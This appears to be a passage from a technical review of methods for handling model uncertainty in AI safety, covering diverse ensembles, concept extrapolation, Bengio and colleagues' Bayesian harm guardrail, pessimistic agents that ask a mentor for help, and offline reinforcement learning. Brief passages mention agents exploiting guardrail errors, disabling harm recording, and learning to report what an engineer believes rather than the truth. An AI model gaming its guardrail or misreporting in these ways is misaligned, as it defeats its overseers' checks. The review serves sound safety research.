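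Model A responds only to speed, so a second copy of A would receive the full penalty of 1. Model B responds to both speed and shine, and its penalty at the recorded stops is only 0.2 when speed is measured in metres per second and shine on a scale from 0 to 1. Training would therefore push a second model towards something like B, even without footage of shiny floors. But it would push the second model just as readily towards one in which stopping distance depends on the colour of the walls.

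Ross and colleagues tested the method by training on the half of each dataset closest to the centre and testing on the outer half. On radar data, the ensemble ranked a positive case above a negative one 96% of the time, compared with 87% for networks that differed only in their random starting values. On mushroom data, the figures were 96% and 92%. On three other datasets, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other.

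*Handling Black Swan Events in Deep Learning with Diversely Extrapolated Neural Networks* (Wabartha, Durand and colleagues, 2020) presents DENN, a method for training models to make different predictions at chosen inputs. DENN trains a reference network *g*, then trains further networks *f* to fit the same data with a penalty of exp(−(*f* − *g*)²/2σ²) at each chosen input. The penalty is 1 when the two predictions are identical and shrinks as they move apart, more slowly when σ is larger. The chosen inputs can be noisy copies of the training data or examples from a similar dataset.

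In one experiment, networks learned from demonstrations to steer a simulated robot arm towards a red sphere. The inputs chosen for disagreement showed a green sphere, and the test showed a blue one. An ordinary ensemble of ten networks was more confident about the blue sphere than about the red one. DENN's networks disagreed more about the blue sphere, so the system could have stopped to ask for a new demonstration. They also disagreed more about a red rectangle, although only colour had varied in training. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) used the same penalty in reinforcement learning to detect unfamiliar conditions.

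Wabartha and colleagues also prove that a linear model with more parameters than data points can fit the data exactly and still differ from the reference by any amount at one chosen input. Rivals that disagree are therefore easy to produce, and the method's value depends on which ones training tends to find.

### D-BAT: a second model that contradicts the first

In *Agree to Disagree* (2022), Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues train a second model to contradict the first on unlabelled inputs. They call the method D-BAT, short for "diversity-by-disagreement training". It trains a first model *h*₁ in the usual way, then looks for a second model *h*₂ that minimises

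(loss of *h*₂ on the training labels) + α × A(*h*₁, *h*₂)

For a question with two possible answers, 0 and 1, the second term adds up the following quantity over the unlabelled inputs:

−log[*p*₁(0)*p*₂(1) + *p*₁(1)*p*₂(0)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to each answer. The expression in brackets is the chance that the models would differ if each drew an answer at random from its own probabilities. Suppose *h*₁ gives a 99% chance that the robot will stop in time on a shiny floor. If *h*₂ also gives 99%, the expression is about 2% and the penalty is 3.9. If *h*₂ gives 1%, the expression is 98% and the penalty is 0.02. The weight α sets how much contradiction counts relative to fit. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models at once, but found this unstable.

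The second model has another use, which is to estimate how wrong the first might be. Suppose at least one model that fits the training data as well as possible, *h**, also gives the right answers in the new conditions. The error of *h*₁ there is then simply how much it disagrees with *h**. Since *h** is one of the models that fit, this can't exceed the largest disagreement between *h*₁ and any of them:

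error(*h*₁) = disagreement(*h*₁, *h**) ≤ max disagreement(*h*₁, *h*), over all *h* that fit the training data

The right-hand side needs no labels from the new conditions, and *h*₂ is trained to reach that maximum. Rejectron's proof rests on much the same reasoning. But training may stop short of the maximum, and the estimate can then be lower than the true error. With a very flexible class, the maximum may be close to total disagreement on any unfamiliar input, which makes the bound true but useless. If no model in the class is right in both conditions, the bound doesn't hold.

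#### What D-BAT learns from coinciding cues

D-BAT is mainly designed for cases where two cues coincide in the training data. Suppose every handwritten 1 is pink and every 5 is orange, and *h*₁ has learned to use colour alone. Neural networks often do this because of their simplicity bias, a tendency to rely on the simplest cue that works. If the unlabelled images mix colours and shapes freely, *h*₂ has to match the labels where colour and shape agree and contradict colour where they conflict. Only a model that uses shape can do both. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for a simplified case with two colours and two shapes, assuming the unlabelled data contain the combinations that the training data lack.

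They tested the method on six datasets. In the coloured digits, colour matched the digit in training and was random in the test. Two "dominoes" datasets joined a digit to a picture of clothing or of a vehicle. The two halves matched in training, but only the picture determined the right answer in the test. The other three were Waterbirds (birds against land or water backgrounds), Office-Home (household and office objects in different visual styles) and Camelyon17 (tissue slides from different hospitals, some with tumours). The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The unlabelled inputs came from the test conditions in the first pair of columns, and from elsewhere, such as a different hospital or other classes of object, in the second.

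| Dataset | Ordinary training | D-BAT, inputs from test conditions | Ordinary training | D-BAT, inputs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3 | 90.2 | 27.1 | 90.1 |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 89.0 |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0 | 73.3 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 88.7 | – | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 80.3 | 88.8 |

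The gains are very large where a misleading cue coincided perfectly with the label, and small or absent on Waterbirds and Office-Home. They also depended on the source of the unlabelled inputs. On the digit-and-vehicle task, replacing the cars and trucks in the unlabelled images with frogs, cats and other classes cut the gain from 23 points to 8. These figures are for the better of two models, which Pagliardini and colleagues picked by validation accuracy, so achieving these gains requires some way of telling which model is better.

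The robot can stop when the models disagree, even if it can't tell which one is right. Pagliardini and colleagues tested this use of disagreement in a further experiment. They trained ensembles of four networks on five classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and used the other five classes as D-BAT's unlabelled inputs. They then showed the ensembles pictures from CIFAR-100, a separate collection. For many of these unfamiliar pictures, ordinary ensembles gave a single class a probability above 0.9, while D-BAT's probabilities were mostly below 0.7. D-BAT's accuracy on familiar classes was slightly lower, at 91.2% compared with 92%.

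D-BAT can also produce a model that relies on a shortcut. If new inputs are easy to tell from old ones, *h*₂ can contradict *h*₁ simply by recognising that an input is new. For example, if the robot's new footage comes from a building with bluer light, *h*₂ might learn to predict a crash whenever the light is blue. The robot would then stop on matt floors there too, and its developers would learn nothing about shine. Benoit and colleagues later studied when these methods fail.

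### DivDis: independent answers instead of opposite ones

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train all the models together as "heads" of one network, which share most of the network but each produce their own answer. Their example is a set of training photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could use the animal and another the background, and both would label every training photograph correctly.

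The method, DivDis, minimises the sum of three terms:

(loss of each head on the training labels) + λ₁ × (mutual information between each pair of heads) + λ₂ × (distance of each head's mix of answers from an expected mix)

Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. Suppose the unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If one head classifies by the animal and the other by the background, knowing one answer reveals nothing about the other, and the mutual information is 0. If both classify by the background, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. It is also 0.69 if one head always gives the opposite of the other's answer, because both still depend on the same cue. DivDis therefore penalises heads that always contradict each other on the new inputs, while D-BAT rewards them.

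A head could also reach zero mutual information by answering "cow" to every unlabelled photograph, since a constant answer carries no information. The third term prevents this by comparing how often a head gives each answer on the unlabelled data with an expected mix of answers. Developers can take that mix from the training labels if they think the unlabelled data will have a similar one.

This makes unmodified DivDis a poor fit for the robot. All 200 recorded stops ended in time, so the expected mix would be 100% safe stops, and every head would have to predict a safe stop throughout the footage. Dropping the third term wouldn't help, because heads that always predict a safe stop already have zero mutual information. To use DivDis, the developers would have to guess how often braking fails on floors where nobody has tried it. D-BAT doesn't require this guess because it directly requires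 a contradicting prediction.

DivDis works well when two cues coincide. Lee, Yao and Finn altered the Waterbirds training data so that water birds always appeared over water and land birds over land, then measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks and 33.4% for an earlier method for diversifying models. On Camelyon17, with about 456,000 labelled and 600,000 unlabelled images, DivDis reached 90.4% on a new hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images.

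DivDis's results were weaker on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the misleading cue is common but not universal. Its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%, with or without group labels for tuning. Another method, JTT, reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels and 40.6% without them.

### Choosing among the models

Once the heads disagree, a few labels can show which one to use. DivDis ranks the unlabelled inputs by how far apart the heads' predictions are, asks for labels on the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. One labelled photograph of a cow on sand would be enough to choose between the animal classifier and the background classifier. Lee, Yao and Finn normally used 16 labels, but one was enough on a digit-and-vehicle task similar to that of Pagliardini and colleagues.

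On tasks where the cues coincided perfectly, DivDis used four new labels and outperformed two methods that retrained a network with 128. The labels helped only because the heads already differed. When Lee, Yao and Finn applied the same selection step to an ordinary ensemble on the altered Waterbirds data, its worst-group accuracy rose only from 34.8% to 36.0%.

Labelling random inputs also works, and people can do it before training, but it wastes labels on cases where the heads agree. A third option, which needs no new labels, is to produce a heat map showing which part of a training image each head relies on. On the digit-and-vehicle task, one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so anyone who knew the purpose of the task could pick the right head from a single image.

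Disagreement between the models would prompt the robot's developers to run the trial stop on a shiny floor, whereas an uncertainty measure from a single model might not. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) gives a toy example in which a model has learned a misleading cue and is confidently wrong where the cue fails. Checking only the cases where such a model is unsure would miss these errors.

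#### HyRe: reweighting instead of choosing

Picking one head discards the others, which is risky if a label is wrong. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) keep all the heads and reweight them after deployment. Their method, HyRe, gives head *k* a weight proportional to exp(−*L*ₖ), where *L*ₖ is the head's total loss on the new labelled examples (for classification, the number of mistakes it made).

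Suppose the robot gives A and B equal weight and then fails a trial stop on a shiny floor, as B predicted. B's weight rises from 50% to 73%, and after five such failures it reaches 99.3%. Updating this slowly makes sense when labels are people's opinions and some will be mistaken, but it is slower than necessary for a braking test with a clear result.

Lee, Williams and colleagues applied HyRe mainly to reward models, networks that score a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. They added 100 heads to a model with two billion parameters, which increased its size by 0.03%. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, the original model scored 88.4% and a plain average of the heads scored 87.1%. Reweighting the heads using five examples from each part of the benchmark raised the score to 88.5%, and using ten raised it to 89.7%. The best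 possible weights, found using the test answers, would have given 93.1%, so the ensemble contained much better combinations than HyRe found with five or ten examples.

On four datasets where the conditions changed instead of people's preferences, including photographs from wildlife cameras, HyRe did no better than the plain average. Lee, Williams and colleagues suggest that no combination of their heads could express the right behaviour. HyRe relies on random differences between its heads rather than training them to disagree, so if every head learns A, reweighting them cannot produce B.

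### Scaling up

D-BAT and DivDis need unlabelled examples that differ from the training data in the right way, which are hard to define for a collection as varied as ImageNet. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) avoids this need by applying D-BAT's penalty to the training images, with more weight on those that are hard for the ensemble. To save computation, the method compares one random pair of models at a time and trains only the last two layers of each network.

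On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong, a single network scored 37.9% and an ordinary ensemble of five scored 39.9%. At this scale, Rubinstein and colleagues' versions of D-BAT and DivDis, also restricted to the last two layers, did worse than the ordinary ensemble, scoring 37.8% and 36.3%. The new method scored 43.0% with five networks and 50.6% with fifty.

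The results for detecting unfamiliar images are less encouraging. The version that was best at detecting mildly corrupted images scored 0.681, where 0.5 is chance, against 0.643 for the best ordinary ensemble. But its five networks gave five different answers to almost every image, including ordinary ones, and its accuracy on ordinary images was 1%. A robot that used it as a world model would get some warning of unfamiliar situations but no usable predictions. The version tuned to detect new kinds of object did so only slightly better than an ordinary ensemble, and its accuracy was 82.9%, against 85.5% for the ordinary ensemble.

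Using hard training examples also means the method no longer draws on the new conditions. None of the robot's 200 stops was hard to predict, so this method would have no examples to use. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) raises a similar objection to methods that train each new model on the mistakes of earlier ones, because these methods fail when the earlier models make no mistakes. It describes the search for a general way to encourage diversity as "still quite open".

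Developers can also create the inputs on which models learn to disagree. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs a random 30% of its training images, then trains small heads to agree on the clear images and disagree on the blurred ones. This is easy to do, but the heads may not disagree on inputs that are unfamiliar in other ways, such as a polished floor when they have only seen matt ones.

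A set of models trained in advance also stays fixed while the planner searches, so among thousands of plans the planner may find one that all the models are wrong about. Once a plan is chosen, a new search for rival models can at least look for the flaw in that particular plan.

### When the goal is in doubt

The same data can fit several possible goals for an AI, as well as several sets of predictions. Stuart Armstrong, of the company Aligned AI, uses "concept extrapolation" to mean extending a concept or goal from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. The AI first generates different extensions, then chooses between them or finds a compromise.

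*Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, illustrates the first step with an old and probably untrue story about a military program that learned to detect the weather instead of tanks. The researchers trained an image classifier on photographs of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and it learned to use brightness. Their algorithm then used unlabelled photographs, in which brightness and tanks were less closely correlated, to find a second classifier that also fitted the original labels.

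The researchers worked out what the second classifier had learned by looking at the photographs on which the two classifiers disagreed most. The top two photographs were enough to show that the second classifier detected tanks. A person can therefore choose between hypotheses without inspecting the network or labelling a dataset. The demonstration includes no accuracy figures or explanation of the algorithm, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show how reliably it works.

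*CoinRun* (2023) applies concept extrapolation to a platform game. In training, the coin that earned the reward was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "reach the right end" fitted the rewards equally well. An agent trained the usual way went right even when the coin was elsewhere. The concept-extrapolation agent formed both hypotheses about the reward and needed only one extra bit of information, to identify the correct one, before it went for the coin.

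That bit had to come from someone who knew the purpose of the game. A trial stop can settle whether A or B predicts braking correctly, but no experiment on the game can show which goal its designers intended. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which trains agents on situations where the intended goal and a substitute call for different actions, assumes a reliable reward signal in those situations but acknowledges that real reward functions may be wrong there.

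*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a harder case, in which an AI learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of which are correct. The AI might learn to report whether the code works or to report what the engineer would say, and both hypotheses fit the labels perfectly. They differ only on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to see. DivDis would ask the engineer to label exactly that code, and the engineer's answers would favour the wrong hypothesis.

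When an AI is unsure which of two goals is correct, it can sometimes satisfy both. For example, an agent that collects the coin and then runs to the right-hand end succeeds under either goal. *CoinRun* includes a "prudent" agent that receives no extra information and maximises the average of the two rewards. Doubt about predictions lacks this advantage, since averaging the robot's two predicted stopping distances gives 0.9 m, which neither model predicts.

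Choosing plans by their average reward can still sacrifice one goal for the other when the two compete. A plan worth 99 under one goal and 1 under the other averages 50, so it beats a plan worth 40 under both. Adding the logarithms of the two rewards instead favors the balanced plan, which scores 7.4 to the lopsided plan's 4.6. But if an AI trained on videos of happy people can't tell whether its goal is happy people or videos of them, this kind of compromise will lead it to produce some of each, and the resources it uses on the videos will be wasted.

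## Acting on the most harmful plausible theory

Averaging the predictions of an AI's world models is risky when they differ on whether an action will cause harm, because many models that predict no harm can outweigh the one that correctly predicts it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose judging an action by whichever theory, among those still credible, gives the highest probability of harm. They use "theory" to mean a world model that also gives this probability.

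They illustrate the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. Suppose nine of ten members put the risk of an action at 1% and the tenth puts it at 90%. The average is 9.9%, so a rule that rejects actions with a risk above 10% would allow this one, even if the tenth member is right. If the committee instead uses its highest estimate, it will never go below the correct member's estimate. Real theories are not equally credible, so it is hard to decide which are credible enough to include.

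The result is a guardrail, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and rejects it if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold *C*. Developers don't have to define harm formally, but the system needs data that are informative about harm. Bengio and colleagues leave the problem of supplying such data to later work.

### When the data are independent

In the simplest case, the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail then uses the theory τ̃ that maximises

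P(τ | data) × P(harm | action, τ)

A theory scores highly on this product if it is both credible and alarming. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after some finite number of observations, the harm estimate of τ̃ is always at least as high as that of the true theory τ*. With enough data, τ* has a higher posterior than any other theory. Writing P for the posterior and *h* for the probability of harm, it follows that

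P(τ*) *h*(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃) *h*(τ̃) ≥ P(τ*) *h*(τ*)

The first step holds because τ* has the highest posterior, and the second because τ̃ has the highest product. Dividing by P(τ*) gives *h*(τ̃) ≥ *h*(τ*).

The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed. It also assumes that no two theories assign the same probabilities to the observations, so it doesn't cover the robot's problem, where models A and B fit the recorded stops equally well. Suppose B is true but has only 0.5% of the posterior, A has the rest, and the chance of a crash is 1% under A and 99% under B. Multiplying each model's posterior by its crash probability gives about 0.010 for A and 0.005 for B, so the guardrail would use A and estimate the risk at 1%.

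### When the data depend on what the agent does

An agent's actions affect what it observes, so its data are rarely independent draws. When they aren't independent, Bengio and colleagues use a different rule, with a parameter α between 0 and 1.

1. List the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest.
2. Keep each theory whose posterior is at least α times the total posterior of itself and all the theories above it.
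3. Use the highest harm estimate among the theories that remain.

Suppose five theories have posteriors of 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%. If α is 0.1, the third theory stays because its 10% is more than a tenth of the first three theories' total, 95%. The fourth is dropped because its 4% is less than a tenth of the first four theories' total, 99%. Lowering α to 0.02 brings the fourth back, and lowering it to 0.01 keeps all five.

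The guarantee requires α to be less than δ times the prior of the true theory, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory then stays on the list permanently, so the guardrail never underestimates the risk. This covers every action at every step, so if the calculation is exact, a planner can't defeat the guardrail by proposing thousands of plans. The guarantee also allows different theories to make identical predictions about the data, as A and B do.

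The proof depends on how far the posterior of the true theory can fall. Let *W* be 1 divided by that posterior. If the true theory generates the data, *W* doesn't rise on average. For example, suppose a coin is fair and the only rival theory is that it always lands heads. The two theories start with equal weight, so *W* is 2. Heads lowers the true theory's posterior to a third, which makes *W* 3. Tails rules out the rival, which makes *W* 1. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average *W* after the flip is still 2.

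The same happens with any set of theories. Each possible observation counts towards the average in proportion to its probability under the true theory. That probability is also in the denominator of the new *W*, so the two cancel.

By Ville's inequality, if a quantity is never negative and doesn't rise on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare *W* to a share price. If the chance were greater than δ, an investor could profit on average by buying the share and selling it once it had risen that far, which is impossible if the price doesn't rise on average. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. Since δ times the prior is more than α, and the total in step 2 is never more than 1, the true theory then always stays on the list.

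The guarantee may require a very small α. With 1,024 equally likely theories and a δ of 5%, α has to be below about 1 in 20,000. If the true theory has a smaller prior, α has to be smaller still, so the guarantee depends heavily on the choice of prior.

Bengio and colleagues also derive a bound that doesn't require a list. It is the highest product of posterior and harm probability, as in the independent case, divided by δ times the prior of the true theory. In this example, that division multiplies the product by more than 20,000, which would usually make the bound far above 1 and therefore useless.

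### Recorded harm and real harm

An AI learns about harm from records, which can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which the harm variable means that harm has occurred with one in which it means that harm has been recorded. For the robot, these might be "the door broke" and "the bumper registered a collision". Both theories make the same predictions while the bumper works, so further collisions don't change their relative weights. If the robot breaks the door while the bumper is faulty, the record shows no harm, and the data favour the incorrect theory that the variable means recorded harm.

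If α is small enough, the α rule will very probably keep both theories on the list until the recording first fails. If disabling the bumper counts as harm under the theory about real harm, the robot will then avoid disabling it in the first place. Averaging over the posterior would give this theory only as much influence as its weight. However, the α rule's protection could lapse after a recording failure that the robot didn't cause, because the evidence would then count against the right theory.

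### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, whose rewards it doesn't know. There are ten arms, each with a known list of ten random bits. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where its list and a hidden ten-bit list both have a 1, and individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent has 1,024 theories, one for each possible hidden list, all with the same prior.

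If a reward exceeds a limit *E*, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode ends after 25 steps, or earlier if the guardrail rejects every arm. *E* is roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. Each pull of an arm whose average reward equals *E* has a 50% chance of causing an explosion, and the chance is 16% if the average is 1 lower.

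The team ran 10,000 episodes with several values of the threshold *C* and four guardrails. One guardrail was given the true theory, which the others lacked, to provide a standard for comparison.

| Guardrail | Harm estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | The actual probability | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at 10% |
| Average | Average over the posterior | No explosions at low thresholds, many at higher ones; usually less reward than with the true theory |
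| Highest product | Theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability | About as cautious as the α rule with a small α |
| α rule, α near 0 | Highest estimate on the list | Rejected almost every arm; few explosions and little reward |
| α rule, middling α | Highest estimate on the list | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| α rule, α near 1 | Highest estimate on the list | Rarely rejected an arm; frequent explosions |

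Even with the true theory, a 10% risk threshold allowed many explosions, because risk accumulates over many actions. An agent that takes 25 actions with a 10% risk each has a 93% chance of at least one explosion, so limiting the risk of each action does not make a long plan safe.

In the experiment, the guarantee holds with 95% confidence only if α is below 1 in 20,000, and a guardrail that strict would probably reject almost every arm. With larger values the agent can earn rewards, but the theorem no longer applies. At the first step, for example, all the theories have equal weight, so an α of 0.1 keeps only ten of the 1,024, chosen by an arbitrary tie-break. At intermediate values, the α rule had no consistent advantage over averaging, which is simpler.

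Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the α rule overestimated the risk, using an agent that chose arms at random and kept going after explosions. For larger values of α, the rule overestimated the risk much more often than the theory guarantees. But the overestimates came from safer arms, where they matter less. For arms with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave an underestimate.

The test was also much easier than a realistic one. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes the experiments as toy settings where the Bayesian calculations can be exact. The true theory was always among the 1,024 and had the same prior as the rest. None of the theories was a contrived rival like model C, since every possible hidden list followed the same simple rule. The agent didn't try to get round the guardrail. The results illustrate the trade-off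 between safety and reward, but can't show whether any value of α would work well with a realistic world model.

### A pessimistic agent that can ask for help

The α rule grew out of earlier work on an agent that plans for the worst. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that takes the most probable world models until together they hold more than a fraction β of the posterior. It then follows the policy π that achieves

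max over π of [min over these models of the expected reward of π]

If β is 0.95, for instance, the agent considers the models that make up the top 95% of the posterior and chooses the policy with the best worst case.

Such an agent has little reason to try anything new. Cohen and Hutter note Gaskett's 2003 finding that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. They add a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe, who can choose an action for the agent. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors and calculates the reward the mentor would earn in that world. It lets the mentor choose if this reward exceeds the worst-case reward of its own best policy by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case reward is zero.

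The robot could therefore let a person drive it over the shiny floor. Once the person had braked there, the robot could use the data to tell A from B and cross without help. Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. In one example where the agent does better, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward of the other, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

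Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to cause such an event, even if nobody has thought to describe it. The probability of this is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

Here *w* is the prior of the true world model. The proof uses a variant that matches this model until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. The constant *c* is the variant's prior divided by *w*. Until the event happens, the two models fit the data equally well, so their relative weights don't change. If β is high enough, the variant stays among the models the agent considers, so any action that causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent must then choose another action or ask the mentor.

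If *w* is a half and *c* is a thousandth, 95% confidence requires a β of 99.9975%. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act for a while first would increase the weight of the true model and make the condition easier to meet.

The variant in the proof is a contrived rival, much like model C. The agent is safe because it takes such hypotheses seriously, but without a mentor they would stop it from acting. The result also applies to welcome events, such as the first cure for a disease, so the agent would tend to leave those to the mentor too.

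Asking for help burdens the mentor, and the results on performance, which hold only in the long run, don't limit how many questions the agent asks before then. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) measure an agent's success by its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is the product of its chances at each step. Even a 99.9% chance at each step gives only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps. They prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough that an agent could learn it in a setting without catastrophes, an agent using their algorithm does almost as well as the mentor, and its rate of asking approaches zero.

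*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this with an agent that acts alone when its situation is close to one where the mentor has already advised it, and otherwise asks for help. The agent doesn't need rival models, but it needs a good measure of closeness. If the measure ignored shine, the agent would treat the polished floor as familiar and act without asking.

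### Finding the worst case in practice

Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a mentor to reduce overcaution in their own guardrail. They warn that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still wrongly imply that harmless actions are harmful. One such theory might be that any action people wouldn't understand is harmful. A mentor could refute many of these theories by demonstrating harmless behaviour, but not this one, because people would understand everything the mentor did.

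Computing the worst case is another open problem. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is practical only with very simple sets of models. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the α rule's list is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. They suggest training a neural network in advance to estimate the posterior and quickly propose cautious theories. They also suggest using partial theories, like the stories people tell before a risky decision about what might go wrong. In reinforcement learning, researchers have tried training a single world model to be pessimistic, which takes less computation.

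Approximation errors may make the agent too cautious if the network wrongly treats a false theory as credible. A more dangerous error is missing a credible theory that predicts harm, because the agent may then cause that harm. Drawing more theories from the same network is unlikely to reveal the omission, since the network gives the missing theory little or no probability.

An agent might also learn to exploit these errors, as planners exploit errors in a world model. The exact bound would prevent this, but a neural network's estimate of it is not guaranteed to. Bengio and colleagues list the problem as unsolved.

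### LawZero's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio is scientific director of LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit developing a "Scientist AI" that would make honest predictions without having goals of its own. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate aim is to build a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models.

The design has changed since the 2024 paper. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to approximate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. Its guardrail estimates the probability *p* of a specified harm if the system gives an answer and if it withholds one. The guardrail withholds the answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by more than a set amount. Because *p* is an average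 over the posterior, the guardrail doesn't search for the theory that makes harm most likely.

Log-odds still make this guardrail sensitive to unlikely theories when the usual risk is low. Suppose the risk of harm is 0.1% if the system withholds its answer. If it answers, theories with 99% of the posterior predict the same risk, but the remaining theories predict a risk of 99%. The average risk, weighted by the posterior, rises only to 1.1%, which a 10% limit would allow. But the odds of harm rise elevenfold, so a guardrail that blocks any answer that doubles the odds would block this answer.

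The paper's main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically understates harm. The theorem's upper bound on the probability of this is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar errors, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. The paper argues that this bound should be small, but acknowledges that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice.

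The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, or establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. These are the robot's main problems. An honest predictor trained on matt floors could give model B very little weight and approve late braking. Like Goel and colleagues' method, the guardrail also assumes that abstaining is safe.

LawZero has published little experimental evidence on these guardrails so far. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the theory's assumptions. In July 2026 LawZero announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining such a predictor with independent checks and operational controls, so that safety doesn't depend on the predictor alone. LawZero's research list in November 2026 included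 experiments on whether language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity, but no test of a worst-case guardrail. The exploding bandit therefore still seems to be the main experimental evidence on the α rule.

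## Ensembles and adversarial models in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns as much reward as possible. Researchers have tried both penalising disagreement between models and planning for the worst case, using neural networks that predict how a simulated body will move. These methods have looser guarantees than the harm bounds of Bengio and colleagues, but they have been tested in much larger experiments than the exploding bandit experiment.

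### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that learns by trial and error usually corrects its own overestimates. If the robot brakes too late on a shiny floor, it hits the door, and the collision becomes part of its data. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has to produce a policy from a fixed set of records, without trying any actions. Each record contains a situation *s*, an action *a*, a reward *r* and the next situation *s*′. This suits hospitals and self-driving cars, where trial and error is dangerous.

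An agent can learn from recorded data by fitting a world model to it and training a policy inside that model. No new experience corrects the model, so the policy can learn to depend on the model's errors, as planners do. Imitating the recorded actions would avoid this, but the agent could do little better than whoever collected the data.

### Penalising uncertain plans: MOPO and MOReL

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, let the policy leave the data at a price. Suppose *u*(*s*, *a*) is an upper limit on the model's error for a given action. They train the policy inside the model on a reduced reward:

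r̃(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − λ*u*(*s*, *a*)

The gap between a policy's predicted and real returns comes from the model's errors at each step. If λ is large enough, subtracting λ*u* at each step therefore turns the predicted return into a lower bound on the real one. Write η(π) for the real return of a policy π, and ε(π) for the total of *u* along the course that the model predicts for it. The policy π̂ that does best on the reduced reward satisfies

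η(π̂) ≥ max over π of [η(π) − 2λε(π)]

The factor of 2 arises because the model may underestimate a good policy by λε(π), and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again. The model should be accurate for the behaviour that produced the data, so π̂ should do about as well as that behaviour or better.

Suppose late braking earns the robot 3 points more than early braking, and *u* is 1.2 m, the gap between models A and B. If λ is 5 points per metre, the penalty is 6 points and the robot brakes early. If λ is 2, the penalty is 2.4 points and the robot brakes late. The theory gives a value for λ, but it assumes that *u* limits the error. Yu and colleagues had no such limit, so they left λ for the user to choose.

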